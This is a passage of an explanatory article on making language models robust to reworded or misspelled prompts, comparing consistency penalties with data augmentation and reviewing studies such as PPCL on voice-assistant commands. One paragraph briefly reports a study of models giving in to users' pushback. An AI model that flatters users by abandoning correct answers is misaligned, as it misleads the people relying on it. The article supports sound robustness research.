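# Consistency penalties and data augmentation as defences against prompt perturbations

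## What is a prompt perturbation, and how is the damage measured?

A prompt perturbation is a change to the wording of a prompt that should not change the answer. The prompt is the text a user gives to a large language model, which is a program that continues text. Users misspell prompts, speech recognition software transcribes them wrongly, and two people rarely word the same request in the same way. A model may answer the original wording (the clean prompt) correctly and then fail on an altered one (the perturbed prompt). Researchers have tried to fix this by training the model further, either on altered copies of its training examples or with an added penalty for answering the two versions differently.

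Developers apply both defences during fine-tuning, when they further train a model that has already learned from a large body of text, using examples of the work they want done. Each example pairs a prompt with a response. The model writes its response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and these probabilities together are called its output distribution.

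Fine-tuning usually measures how bad the model's output is with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target token. A probability of 0.9 on the right token gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional form, which counts only the response tokens and not the prompt tokens, before proposing a variant. The loss also scores each example separately, so it doesn't compare the response to one wording with the response to another.

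### Kinds of perturbation

The clearest examples come from voice assistants. In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to turn a spoken command into an intent (what the user wants done) and a set of details such as times and names. A model correctly interpreted one command in their data, "give me more lite", as a request to brighten the lights. When they replaced words with oronyms, which sound alike but mean something else, the command became "give mi moore lite", and the model looked for an email contact called "mi moore".

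A synonym perturbation replaces words with others of similar meaning, such as changing "wake me up at five am" to "rouse me at five am". Qiang and colleagues took their synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and changed at most three words in a command. A paraphrase may reword the whole sentence. In their example, "create an alarm for today at ten am" became "set a reminder for today at ten am", and the model classified the request as one for the calendar instead of the alarm clock. The pair had passed their automatic check for similar meaning, and they count the model's answer as an error, though a person might well give the same answer, since reminders and alarms are different things on most phones.

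Every perturbation is assumed to preserve enough of the question's meaning that the answer should stay the same, and researchers have to check this assumption. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to inspect samples of its perturbed questions and human annotators to inspect the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the information needed to answer it.

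Some perturbations change the wording around an example but leave the example itself unchanged. A template is the fixed wording of a task into which each example is inserted, so changing the template alters the instruction for a whole test. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked models "Is this statement factually correct?" in one template and "Is the following statement accurate?" in another, followed by the same statement.

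An added cue is misleading text that the model should ignore, placed beside an unchanged question. It is most often a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is B, but I'd like to check." The damage is harder to measure than with a synonym swap, because a changed answer may be an improvement. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how eleven leading models respond to pushback, found that a single rate of changed answers combines cases where models give in to the user with cases where they correct their own mistakes.

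### The two remedies in words

Data augmentation adds perturbed copies of the training examples to the training set, with the original answers as targets, and leaves the loss function unchanged. For example, "Give mi moore lite" is added with the instruction to brighten the lights as its correct answer.

A consistency penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows as the model's outputs, losses or internal states on the clean and perturbed prompts diverge. Unlike augmentation, which trains the model to answer each version correctly, the penalty trains it to treat the versions alike. By itself, a penalty on outputs is zero when both outputs are identical, even if they are wrong. Developers can combine the two methods, as Qiang and colleagues did in prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL).

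### Performance drop rate and recovery

To express the damage, Qiang and colleagues use the performance drop rate (PDR), the share of its clean score that a model loses on perturbed prompts:

PDR = 1 − (perturbed score ÷ clean score)

Their fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7b, a model with seven billion parameters, identified the intent of 89.18% of clean commands and 74.31% of the same commands with oronyms, a PDR of 16.67%. Recovery is the share of the original PDR that a training method removes:

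Recovery = (PDR before − PDR after) ÷ PDR before

In this invented example, a model scores 90 on clean prompts and 72 on perturbed ones, so its PDR is 20%. After robustness training it scores 90 and 81, so the PDR is 10% and the recovery is 50%. The third row shows a much less desirable way to get the same 50% recovery.

| Model | Clean score | Perturbed score | PDR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
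| Before robustness training | 90 | 72 | 20% | – |
| Perturbed score rises | 90 | 81 | 10% | 50% |
| Clean score falls | 80 | 72 | 10% | 50% |
| Both scores rise | 95 | 76 | 20% | 0% |

When the clean score falls to 80 and the perturbed score stays at 72, users with standard wording lose ten points and users with unusual wording gain nothing. The PDR halves only because the clean score fell. In the last row, both groups gain, but recovery is zero.

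Qiang and colleagues report a real contrast of this sort. They prompted GPT-3.5 without any examples or training for the task, and its score fell from 61.39% on clean commands to 60.69% with oronyms, a PDR of about 1%. GPT-3.5 is far more robust by PDR than the fine-tuned LLaMA-7b, but LLaMA-7b understood many more of the garbled commands (74.31% against 60.69%) and would be the better choice for a voice assistant.

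Recovery is also a weak measure when the original drop is small. If the clean score is 90, cutting the PDR from 2% to 1% is again a recovery of 50%, but on a test of 1,000 questions that is nine more correct answers. A recovery figure therefore means little without the two raw scores.

### Template gap and agreement

PDR compares one clean set with one perturbed set. When a task has many templates and none is the natural original, researchers can instead report the best-to-worst template gap, which is the difference between a model's scores under its most and least favourable templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, measured this gap on tasks that the models had not seen in training, scoring answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference text. Llama3.2-1B, a small model fine-tuned on one template per dataset, averaged 0.479, with a gap of 0.419. Sizeable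 gaps remained with every robustness method tested. Since the gap depends on two extremes, it can only widen as researchers add templates, so gaps from studies with different numbers of templates are hard to compare.

All of these measures rest on average scores, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, gave four models reworded multiple-choice questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy, so the PDR would have been close to zero, but between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. Some went from right to wrong, others went from wrong to right, and a switch between two wrong answers does not affect accuracy. This is a serious fault for a pathologist who expects the same slide to yield the same diagnosis.

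Agreement across wordings is the share of cases in which the model returns the same answer to different versions of a question. Because many models vary a little from run to run, Bellibatlu and colleagues also send the identical prompt twice and subtract that baseline variation to isolate the effect of the wording.

Agreement has the opposite limitation. It compares a model's answers with each other, not with the correct answer, so it cannot distinguish a model that is reliably right from one that is reliably wrong. A model that answers "B" to every four-option question, however it is phrased, has perfect agreement but is right about a quarter of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that their score gives the full 1.0 to a model that gets every item wrong in the same way under both wordings.

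Measuring only consistency can miss a drop in accuracy. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to check its answers against a paraphrase of the question. On mathematics problems, the model's consistency score, which rises as accuracy varies less between paraphrases, went from 1.924 to 2.316, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%.

Counting questions in four groups avoids both blind spots. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) separates problems a model gets right under every wording, problems it gets wrong under every wording, problems it gets right in the original wording but wrong in some rewording, and problems it gets wrong in the original but right in some rewording. Mistral-7B, an older and weaker model, failed 53.4% of a set of hard mathematics problems under every wording. Its results on those problems are already entirely stable, so greater consistency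 would not improve them.

### How sensitive are current models?

Romanou and colleagues give the broadest recent measurement. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests and recorded the largest loss of accuracy that any single change in each family caused. Averaged over the six tests, typos and other word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.49 points, while paraphrases lowered it by only 0.38. GPT-5, run with minimal internal reasoning, lost 9.32 and 5.66 points respectively. These are worst cases within each family, so an ordinary typo does less harm. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have tidied the questions and made them easier. Having Claude reason step by step before answering only slightly reduced its average loss under the most damaging word-level changes, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

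Other evidence is more reassuring. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three styles of prompt: a bare question, an elaborate expert persona with a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. GPT-5, this time with its reasoning switched on, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Few answers can have changed between styles, because even if the model missed entirely different questions under two of them, those would make up less than 3% of the test questions. Ku varied only the instructions and did not reword the questions or add typos, so the result does not contradict the losses that Romanou and colleagues found.

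Researchers dispute how much of the reported sensitivity comes from the models themselves. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of it to scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, or search its reply for an exact string, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as a mistake. Hua and colleagues ran seven models under twelve templates and had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. For Gemma-2 on a science test, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates dropped from 0.28 to 0.005.

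That is a strong case against the older scoring methods, but the problem remains. When human annotators marked a sample of the answers for Hua and colleagues, 27% of the questions did not get the same verdict under all twelve templates. On a set of very hard science questions, the share was 48%. Average accuracy can hold steady even when verdicts on individual questions change, as it did on the tissue slides.

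Thakur and colleagues also used a language model as judge, let the models reason step by step, and still found large effects. Phi-4, a mid-sized open model, scored 93.4% on a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. Its score falls to 38.2% if a problem counts only when the model solves every version, and rises to 99.2% if solving any one version is enough. The 38.2% is compatible with a modest failure rate on any one wording, because there were about twenty rewordings per problem on average, and a model with an independent 5% chance of failing each of twenty versions would solve all of them only 36% of the time.

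This evidence best fits a middle position, in which strict matching accounts for part of the measured drop and the rest is real. In *Text2NGAC* (2026), where the task was to extract formal access rules from written policies, about half of the drop under rewording came from strict matching. For instance, an output might copy a verb from the paraphrase and so no longer match the reference. Using a model as judge instead does not fully solve the problem, because the judge is also sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rate the coherence of summaries from one to five. It repeated its rating 91.6% of the time when they sent the same instruction again, and 73.6% of the time when they reworded it. On yes-or-no questions of fact, the two figures were much closer, at 99.0% and 96.0%.

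The scoring method can affect how well robustness training appears to work. Sadrieh and Štefánik observed that Llama models without fine-tuning largely failed to follow the format specified in the prompt. Training on many templates can teach a model that format. Its scores under strict matching will then rise, which will look like recovery from the perturbation even if the model understands reworded questions no better than before.

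## What does a consistency penalty add to training on perturbed copies?

Data augmentation and PPCL can start from the same data: a set of clean prompts, a perturbed copy of each, and the correct answers. They differ in one term of the loss. If L_C is the cross-entropy loss on the clean prompt and L_P the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed prompt, augmentation minimises

L_C + L_P

while PPCL, as Qiang and colleagues define it, minimises

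λ1·L_C + λ2·L_P + λ3·L_JS

L_JS is the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which measures how far apart the model's outputs on the two prompts are. The developer sets the three weights, λ1, λ2 and λ3. With λ1 and λ2 at 1 and λ3 at 0, PPCL becomes plain augmentation.

The ideal end point is the same with or without the JS term, because L_C, L_P and JS are all zero for a model that gives probability 1 to the correct answer on both prompts. Real training stops well short of that, and the JS term affects which imperfect model it produces.

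### One training step

Qiang and colleagues first fine-tuned their model in the ordinary way for five epochs (passes through the training data), then for two more with the PPCL objective. A PPCL step pairs a clean command, such as "wake me up at five am this week", with a perturbed copy, which might replace "wake" with "rouse". The target response labels "five" and "am" as "time", "this" and "week" as "date", and every other word as "other".

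In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), the model processes both prompts. For each one, it predicts every response token from the prompt and the correct tokens before it, so an early mistake can't affect the rest of the comparison. The probability of the correct token goes into L_C or L_P, and the JS term uses the whole output distribution.

JS builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution, a, is from another, b:

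KL(a‖b) = Σ a_i · ln(a_i ÷ b_i)

KL gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. JS avoids this by measuring both distributions against their midpoint. For the clean output c and the perturbed output p, with m = ½(c + p):

JS(c, p) = ½·KL(c‖m) + ½·KL(p‖m)

The JS divergence is zero when the outputs are identical and ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when they have nothing in common. For oronyms and synonyms, Qiang and colleagues compute it at every position of the response and take the mean. The training software then adds the three terms, computes the gradient (how much to change each parameter, and in which direction, to lower the total) and updates the model.

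The JS term adds little computation, because augmentation also has to process both prompts. But it requires both versions of an example to be in the same batch, the group of examples used for one update, whereas augmentation alone allows them to be in different batches.

### What averaging loses on paraphrases

Comparing the model's distributions position by position only works if the positions line up. They do when a synonym replaces one word, because the fifth label still belongs to the fifth word. A paraphrase may be longer or shorter than the original, so Qiang and colleagues average the distributions over all positions in each response and compute a single JS divergence between the two averages.

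Averaging the model's predictions across positions discards their order. Suppose a response consists of two labels. On the clean prompt, the model assigns probability 0.9 to "time" and 0.1 to "date" in the first position, and the reverse in the second. On the perturbed prompt, the model swaps these two distributions. Both prompts give an average of (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty is zero. Comparing the predictions position by position would give 0.368 nats at each position, more than half of the maximum.

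PPCL would still penalise this mistake through L_P, because each correct label has a probability of only 0.1 on the perturbed prompt, which gives a loss of 2.3 per label. Without L_P, a penalty on averages would not detect the swap.

Ignoring order also helps when a paraphrase rearranges the command. In "this week, wake me up at five am", the date comes first, so the correct labels appear in a different order, and a comparison by position would penalise a correct response. Qiang and colleagues had to generate new labels for their paraphrased test commands for this reason. The averaged penalty allows the correct reordering, but it also allows the mistaken swap.

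Long responses cause another problem. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) argues that penalties over a whole output dilute local failures, and proposes splitting both outputs into segments, for example at punctuation marks, and comparing the segments instead. If a model is certain of every label in a hypothetical fifty-label response, half "time" and half "date", and perturbation changes exactly one label, the mean of the position-by-position JS divergences is about 0.014 nats. The JS divergence between the two outputs' average label distributions is only about 0.0002 nats, some seventy times smaller, even though a single wrong label could set an alarm for the wrong day.

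### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a model chooses among three readings of "give me more lite": brighten the lights (correct), find an email contact, or play music. On the clean prompt, its probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). On "give mi moore lite", one version of the model outputs (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and another outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so L_P is −ln 0.4, or 0.916, for both versions. But if the assistant acts on the most probable reading, the version with (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) searches the user's contacts, while the version with (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) brightens the lights.

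| Measure | Perturbed output (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | Perturbed output (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss (L_P) | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Squared difference of the root losses | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| JS divergence | 0.107 | 0.086 |
| KL, clean to perturbed | 0.394 | 0.335 |
| KL, perturbed to clean | 0.527 | 0.382 |
| Squared distance between probabilities | 0.320 | 0.240 |

The first two rows use only the losses and can't distinguish the two versions. The squared difference of the root losses is a penalty that pulls the clean and perturbed losses together. Every measure that compares the full outputs is higher for the version that picks the wrong reading.

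The difference is small, however. With all three weights at 1, the total PPCL loss is 1.246 for (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and 1.226 for (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), less than 2% apart. Plain augmentation also treats the two outputs differently, even though it gives them equal losses, because its gradient lowers each wrong answer's score in proportion to that answer's probability. It pushes the email contact's score down harder when that answer has a probability of 0.5 than when it has 0.3. For the output (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the JS term strengthens the upward push on the correct answer by about a sixth. When the clean answer is right, the penalty mostly reinforces the updates that augmentation already makes.

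The contrast is starker when the model is wrong on both prompts. Suppose the clean output is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and the perturbed output is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). The assistant searches the contacts in response to one wording and plays music in response to the other. The two losses are equal, so a penalty that compares losses is zero. The JS divergence is 0.146 nats, higher than in either column of the table. As with the tissue slides, this instability would not be visible in the accuracy either.

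### Choosing a distance

JS is only one way to measure disagreement. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes consistency methods by how they vary the input, what they require to agree, how they measure disagreement and how they enforce agreement. PPCL compares the model's outputs, but some methods compare its internal states.

KL has no upper limit. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the perturbed one, that answer alone contributes more than 5 nats to the KL from clean to perturbed. JS can't exceed 0.693 nats. A paraphrase that changes a command's meaning can therefore dominate a KL penalty for a whole batch, but its effect on a JS penalty is limited. In PPCL, this limit protects the model only partly, because L_P is also unbounded and trains the model on the same paraphrase.

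A squared distance is a simpler penalty. In *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) recommend applying it to the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They trained small image models to recognise handwritten digits and measured accuracy under the worst of several alterations. On rotated digits, plain augmentation scored 93.4%, a KL penalty 94.2% and the squared distance 95.3%. With altered textures, the KL penalty scored only 9.8%, about chance level for ten digits, and the squared distance scored 99.0%, no better than plain augmentation at 99.1%.

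The collapse on texture looks more like a failed training run than a general defect of KL, which worked on the rotated digits. These results are also weak evidence about language models, which have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. A squared distance on logits counts a disagreement about a very unlikely token as heavily as one about a likely answer. It can also be positive when the output probabilities are identical, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. KL and JS compare the probabilities, so they avoid both problems.

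### Which output should move?

Because JS is symmetric, the penalty in PPCL moves each output towards the other. Moving the clean output towards the perturbed one is usually undesirable. In the example with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the JS term pushes down the score of the correct answer on the clean prompt, but L_C pushes it up about three times as strongly, so with equal weights the clean answer still improves. If λ3 were more than about three times λ1, the combined loss would push that score down for as long as the outputs stayed this far apart.

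Qiang and colleagues tuned the three weights separately for each dataset and advise others to do the same. Sadrieh and Štefánik found tuning less necessary. They set λ3 to 1, and performance on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, was stable for values from 0.1 to 10. Pairs as far apart as the one above may be uncommon once training is under way, which would explain why a weight of 10 did not visibly reduce performance.

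Developers can also hold the clean output fixed with a stop-gradient, which makes the software treat a value as a constant when it computes the update. The size of the penalty stays the same, but it moves only the perturbed output. This makes sense if the model is more reliable on clean prompts, as it usually is. If the clean answer is wrong, the penalty pulls the perturbed output towards the error, which in PPCL would conflict with L_P.

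Published methods differ on which output is trained to match the other, and the difference is easy to miss in the notation. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) places the stop-gradient on the perturbed side, with the stated aim of preventing a collapse to a uniform output. Its text describes training the perturbed output to match the clean one, but its formula holds the perturbed output fixed and moves the clean output toward it. A developer who copied the formula would train the model to respond to the clean prompt more as it does to the perturbed one.

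Some tasks have several templates of equal standing, so there is no clean prompt to compare the others against. Sadrieh averages the JS divergence over every pair of templates, so five templates give ten comparisons per example. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) instead trains the outputs towards a consensus across the wordings, and skips any example on which the wordings produce no majority answer.

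A consistency penalty can also demand more agreement than the task needs. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, train models that answer questions about images, and want the final answer to stay the same when the prompt changes. Their penalty is the KL divergence between the perturbed and clean outputs at each token, which they describe as a practical stand-in for agreement on the answer. But a model may reason in different words and still reach the same answer, and a token-level penalty discourages that harmless variation too. This is less of a concern for a voice assistant that outputs short labels, which leave hardly any room for such variation.

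### Aligning losses when the correct answer changes

The abstract of Qiang and colleagues' paper describes PPCL as reducing the divergence between the losses on clean and perturbed prompts. Their equations compare output distributions, which is a different method. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, do align losses. With ℓ for the loss on the original example and ℓ′ for the loss on the altered one, they minimise

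½ℓ + ½ℓ′ + λ(√ℓ − √ℓ′)²

The first two terms are ordinary augmentation. The last is the penalty that came to 0.235 for both perturbed outputs in the worked example.

Loss alignment is designed for alterations that change the correct answer. In one example, a model is shown a photograph of two zebras and asked how many there are. After an editor removes one zebra, the answer should change from "two" to "one". A penalty on outputs would push the model to give the same answer for both pictures, which would be wrong for one of them. Loss alignment instead pushes the model to be as confident of "one" for the edited picture as it is of "two" for the original.

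Huang and colleagues' tests on dialogue show how much this matters. The model had to track what a user wanted from a booking service, including place names. They created the altered examples by scrambling these names, so that "cambridge" might become "bmcedrgia", and changing the correct answer to match. They then tested the model on the original dialogues, set in Britain, and on versions with American place names that it had not seen in training. The scores are the share of turns in which the model got every detail right.

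| Training method | Original test | Unfamiliar place names |
|---|---|---|
| No altered examples | 54.8% | 48.4% |
| Augmentation | 59.2% | 53.1% |
| KL penalty on outputs | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Loss alignment | 60.0% | 56.1% |

The KL penalty did worse than no robustness training, as one would expect from a penalty that discourages the model from using the name in the prompt. Loss alignment beat augmentation by less than a point on the original test and by three points on the unfamiliar names. On a set of edited pictures like the one with the zebras, accuracy was 48.3% with augmentation, 48.2% with the KL penalty and 49.8% with loss alignment. The methods differed more in how often the model stayed correct on the edited picture after getting the original right: 56% with augmentation, 35% with the KL penalty and 72% with loss alignment.

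With the square roots, the same gap between the two losses gives a smaller penalty when both losses are high. Early in training, the losses might be 4 and 5, giving a penalty of only 0.06. Later they might be 0 and 1, giving a penalty of 1. The model can therefore learn the task first, and the penalty pushes it to treat the versions alike once it does well on the originals. Huang and colleagues also tried the plain difference between the losses, which would be 1 in both cases. In a test with the digits 6 and 9, where turning one upside down produces the other, models trained with the plain difference did no better than random guessing when the penalty had a high weight.

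Loss alignment gives the model no new information about the wrong answers. Differentiating its formula shows that it only reweights the two gradients that augmentation already uses. In the worked example, with λ at 1, the weight on the perturbed gradient rises from 0.5 to about 1.0, and the weight on the clean gradient drops from 0.5 to about −0.5. The negative weight means that this step raises the loss on the clean prompt. The method also assumes that both versions should be equally easy for the model, which is doubtful when one contains "cambridge" and the other "bmcedrgia".

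The choice of method matters less when the correct answer stays the same. Huang and colleagues also removed objects irrelevant to the question from pictures, and augmentation, the KL penalty and loss alignment gave accuracies within 0.2 points of each other. The model changed its answer on 7.5%, 7.1% and 6.3% of the pictures respectively. A penalty on outputs is therefore a reasonable choice for rewordings of a prompt, with the advantage that it also penalises switches between two wrong answers.

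Loss alignment is worth reconsidering when templates call for different replies, such as "yes" in one and "true" in another. Sadrieh had to leave such templates out of the PPCL training because the JS comparison requires a shared target, but a penalty on the difference between losses could include them.

### Origins in semi-supervised learning

Consistency penalties come from semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) compared several methods for classifying images. One, the Π-Model, passes the same unlabelled image through the network twice with random variation and penalises the difference between the outputs. The output used as the target can change quickly during training, so Mean Teacher gets a steadier target by using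 a running average of the network's past parameters. Virtual Adversarial Training searches for the tiny change to the image that would alter the output most.

Oliver and colleagues found that, with 4,000 labelled images, the Π-Model reduced the error rate from 20.3% to 16.4%. An earlier paper had reported a reduction from 34.9% to 12.4% for the same method. Much of the difference came from the baseline, which Oliver and colleagues had tuned as carefully as the Π-Model. Any comparison between a consistency penalty and augmentation can be misleading in the same way if one is tuned more carefully than the other.

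Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, applied the approach to text as well as images. They paraphrased unlabelled sentences by translating them from English into French and back, then trained the model to give each paraphrase the same output as the original. They held the original's output fixed. In their image tests, they also left out examples on which the model had low confidence, so that it would not be trained on its own guesses. The model trained with only 20 labelled film reviews had a 4.2% error rate in classifying test reviews as positive or negative, lower than that of the best earlier model, which had trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

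Others soon adapted the penalty to longer outputs. Lowell, Howard and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, averaged the KL over the words for tasks that label every word in a sentence, much as PPCL later did with JS. *Improving Zero and Few-Shot Abstractive Summarization with Intermediate Fine-tuning and Data Augmentation* (2020) applied the penalty to writing summaries, again holding the output on the original text fixed.

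In Xie and colleagues' work, the model could learn from unlabelled reviews only through the penalty. They attribute its benefit to spreading labels. If a labelled review resembles an unlabelled one, which resembles another, and so on, the penalty can pass the label to all of them, while augmentation reaches only direct paraphrases of labelled reviews. PPCL has no unlabelled examples, and L_P already trains the model on every perturbed prompt with its correct answer.

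## What happened when the two were compared on voice-assistant commands?

The claim that a consistency penalty reduces the data needed comes from a study of voice assistants. In March 2024, Qiang and colleagues reported that PPCL beat data augmentation "while using ten times fewer augmented data samples". They tested it on LLaMA-7b, the smallest of a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. The model is now old, and Sadrieh and Štefánik later found that simpler ways of arranging the training data mostly matched or beat PPCL on unfamiliar tasks. The study is still useful because it tested the same perturbed copies with and without the penalty.

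### Intents, slots and three datasets

The models in the study performed intent classification, which picks a command's intent from a fixed list, and slot filling, which labels the words that carry the details. In the example "what is the temperature in new york", from *MASSIVE* (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022), the intent is a weather query, "temperature" fills a slot for the kind of weather information, and "new york" fills a slot for the place. An assistant that gets the intent right can still look up the wrong city if it fills the place slot incorrectly.

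Qiang and colleagues used three datasets. They scored intents by accuracy and slots by F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the model finds.

| Dataset | Subject | Training commands | Test commands | Intents | Slot labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE | General voice assistant | 11,514 | 2,974 | 60 | 56 |
| ATIS | Airline travel | 4,478 | 893 | 18 | 127 |
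| SNIPS | Home assistant | 13,084 | 700 | 7 | 72 |

MASSIVE covers 51 languages, but Qiang and colleagues used only the American English commands. ATIS dates from 1990, and FitzGerald and colleagues mention doubts about what researchers can still learn from it. SNIPS comes from the company of the same name. *Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's assistant as running on the user's own device.

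MASSIVE is the hardest of the three datasets for intent classification. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 small open models, giving them the list of possible intents but no training for the task. None reached 80% on MASSIVE, whereas 32 scored above 80% on SNIPS, including some that did very badly elsewhere. Some of the difficulty lies in MASSIVE's labels, since the most common error for 21 of the models was to confuse a request to play music with a question about music.

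Fine-tuning a model for a fixed list of commands still makes sense in some settings. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which they only prompted. On ATIS, RoBERTa identified 95.9% of intents and Claude 84.1%. On a broader dataset with 150 intents, they scored about the same, with RoBERTa at 89.1% and Claude at 88.5%.

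### Preparing the model and the perturbed commands

Slot filling is hard for a text generator because it has to produce one label per word and keep count. Qiang and colleagues therefore numbered the words in the prompt and trained the model to repeat each number with its label. On MASSIVE, this raised the slot score from 75.72 to 80.45 but lowered intent accuracy by 0.7 points. After five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA-7b was about level with JointBERT, an older classifier built for the task. LLaMA-7b scored 88.01% on intents and 80.45 on slots, compared with 89.44% and 80.43 for JointBERT.

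They then perturbed the commands using oronyms from a pronouncing dictionary, synonyms from WordNet, and paraphrases from a language model trained for paraphrasing. They did not replace words closely tied to the domain, intent and slot labels. For example, an oronym changed "review all alarms" to "review aul alarms", a synonym changed "email to new contact" to "email to novel contact", and a paraphrase changed "how old is mariah carey" to "what is the age of mariah carey".

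Finally, they discarded any perturbed command that scored below 0.85 against the original on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) turns each token into a vector that reflects its context, matches it with the most similar token in the other sentence, and averages the similarities.

A threshold of 0.85 may be less strict than it sounds. According to PyPI's *BERTScore*, the software's download page, good and bad pairs get very similar scores when the vectors come from RoBERTa. A usage example in CERN's *bert-score 0.3.13* converts a raw score of 0.959 to 0.759 on a scale where random pairs of sentences average zero, which implies that a random pair would have a raw score of about 0.83. Qiang and colleagues don't specify which model or scale they used, but if they used raw scores from this model, 0.85 is a low threshold. One of their synonym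 examples turns "pink is all we need" into "pink is all we ask", although "need" and "ask" aren't close synonyms.

Every perturbed command kept its original intent label, and those with oronyms or synonyms kept their slot labels too. For paraphrases, a program generated new slot labels from the original annotations. Some paraphrases change what the user is asking for, as in the reminder and alarm example.

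### The results on MASSIVE

Qiang and colleagues compared PPCL with augmentation on small and large sets of perturbed copies. The small sets contain about 3,000 oronym copies, 5,000 synonym copies or 6,000 paraphrases, and the large ones about 50,000 copies. They also tried "JS only", which keeps the cross-entropy loss on clean commands and adds the JS penalty, but gives the model no correct answers for the perturbed commands. All percentages after the second column are recoveries.

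| Perturbation and task | PDR before | JS only, small set | Augmentation, small set | Augmentation, large set | PPCL, small set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oronyms, intent | 16.67% | 5% | 46% | 45% | 47% |
| Oronyms, slots | 40.75% | 19% | 55% | 51% | 62% |
| Synonyms, intent | 13.94% | 13% | 60% | 71% | 73% |
| Synonyms, slots | 9.72% | 19% | 47% | 53% | 85% |
| Paraphrases, intent | 8.62% | 9% | 31% | 57% | 57% |
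| Paraphrases, slots | 16.14% | 6% | 45% | 74% | 60% |
| **Average, intent** | 13.08% | 9% | 46% | 58% | 59% |
| **Average, slots** | 22.20% | 15% | 49% | 59% | 69% |

Qiang and colleagues describe the small sets in their text as one copy per command, which would make 11,514 copies. The counts above, from their results table, imply that only a quarter to a half of the training commands had a perturbed partner. They don't explain the shortfall, but the filter may have rejected the rest. The large sets are close in size to the 57,570 copies that five per command would make, so they may cover more of the original commands as well as more versions of each.

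The JS penalty by itself did little, with recoveries of 5% to 19%. This is surprising at first, since the clean output was right nearly nine times in ten and should have been a good target. Because of the shape of the JS divergence, the penalty is weakest at correcting the model's most confident mistakes, which may partly explain the result. Suppose a model choosing between two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.99 on the clean command and 0.01 on the garbled one. At equal weights, the cross-entropy loss on the garbled command pushes the correct label's score up about forty times as hard as the JS term does.

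The penalty was much more useful with the correct answers in place. With the same number of copies, PPCL recovered more than small-set augmentation in all six rows, by an average of 13 points on intents and 20 on slots. The benefit was one point for oronym intents but 38 for synonym slots.

These are shares of a drop, so they look larger than the change a user would notice. If robustness training didn't change the clean scores, the penalty added about 1.3 points of intent accuracy and 2.5 points of slot F1 to the average perturbed score. Qiang and colleagues give only drop rates and recoveries for the repaired models, not the clean and perturbed scores behind them, so their results can't rule out a fall in the clean score, which would also raise recovery.

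### Where "ten times fewer" comes from

The data-efficiency claim is based on comparing PPCL with a small set to augmentation with a large one. The "ten times" figure is approximate, since the large set was about 17 times the size of the small one for oronyms, 10 times for synonyms and 8 times for paraphrases.

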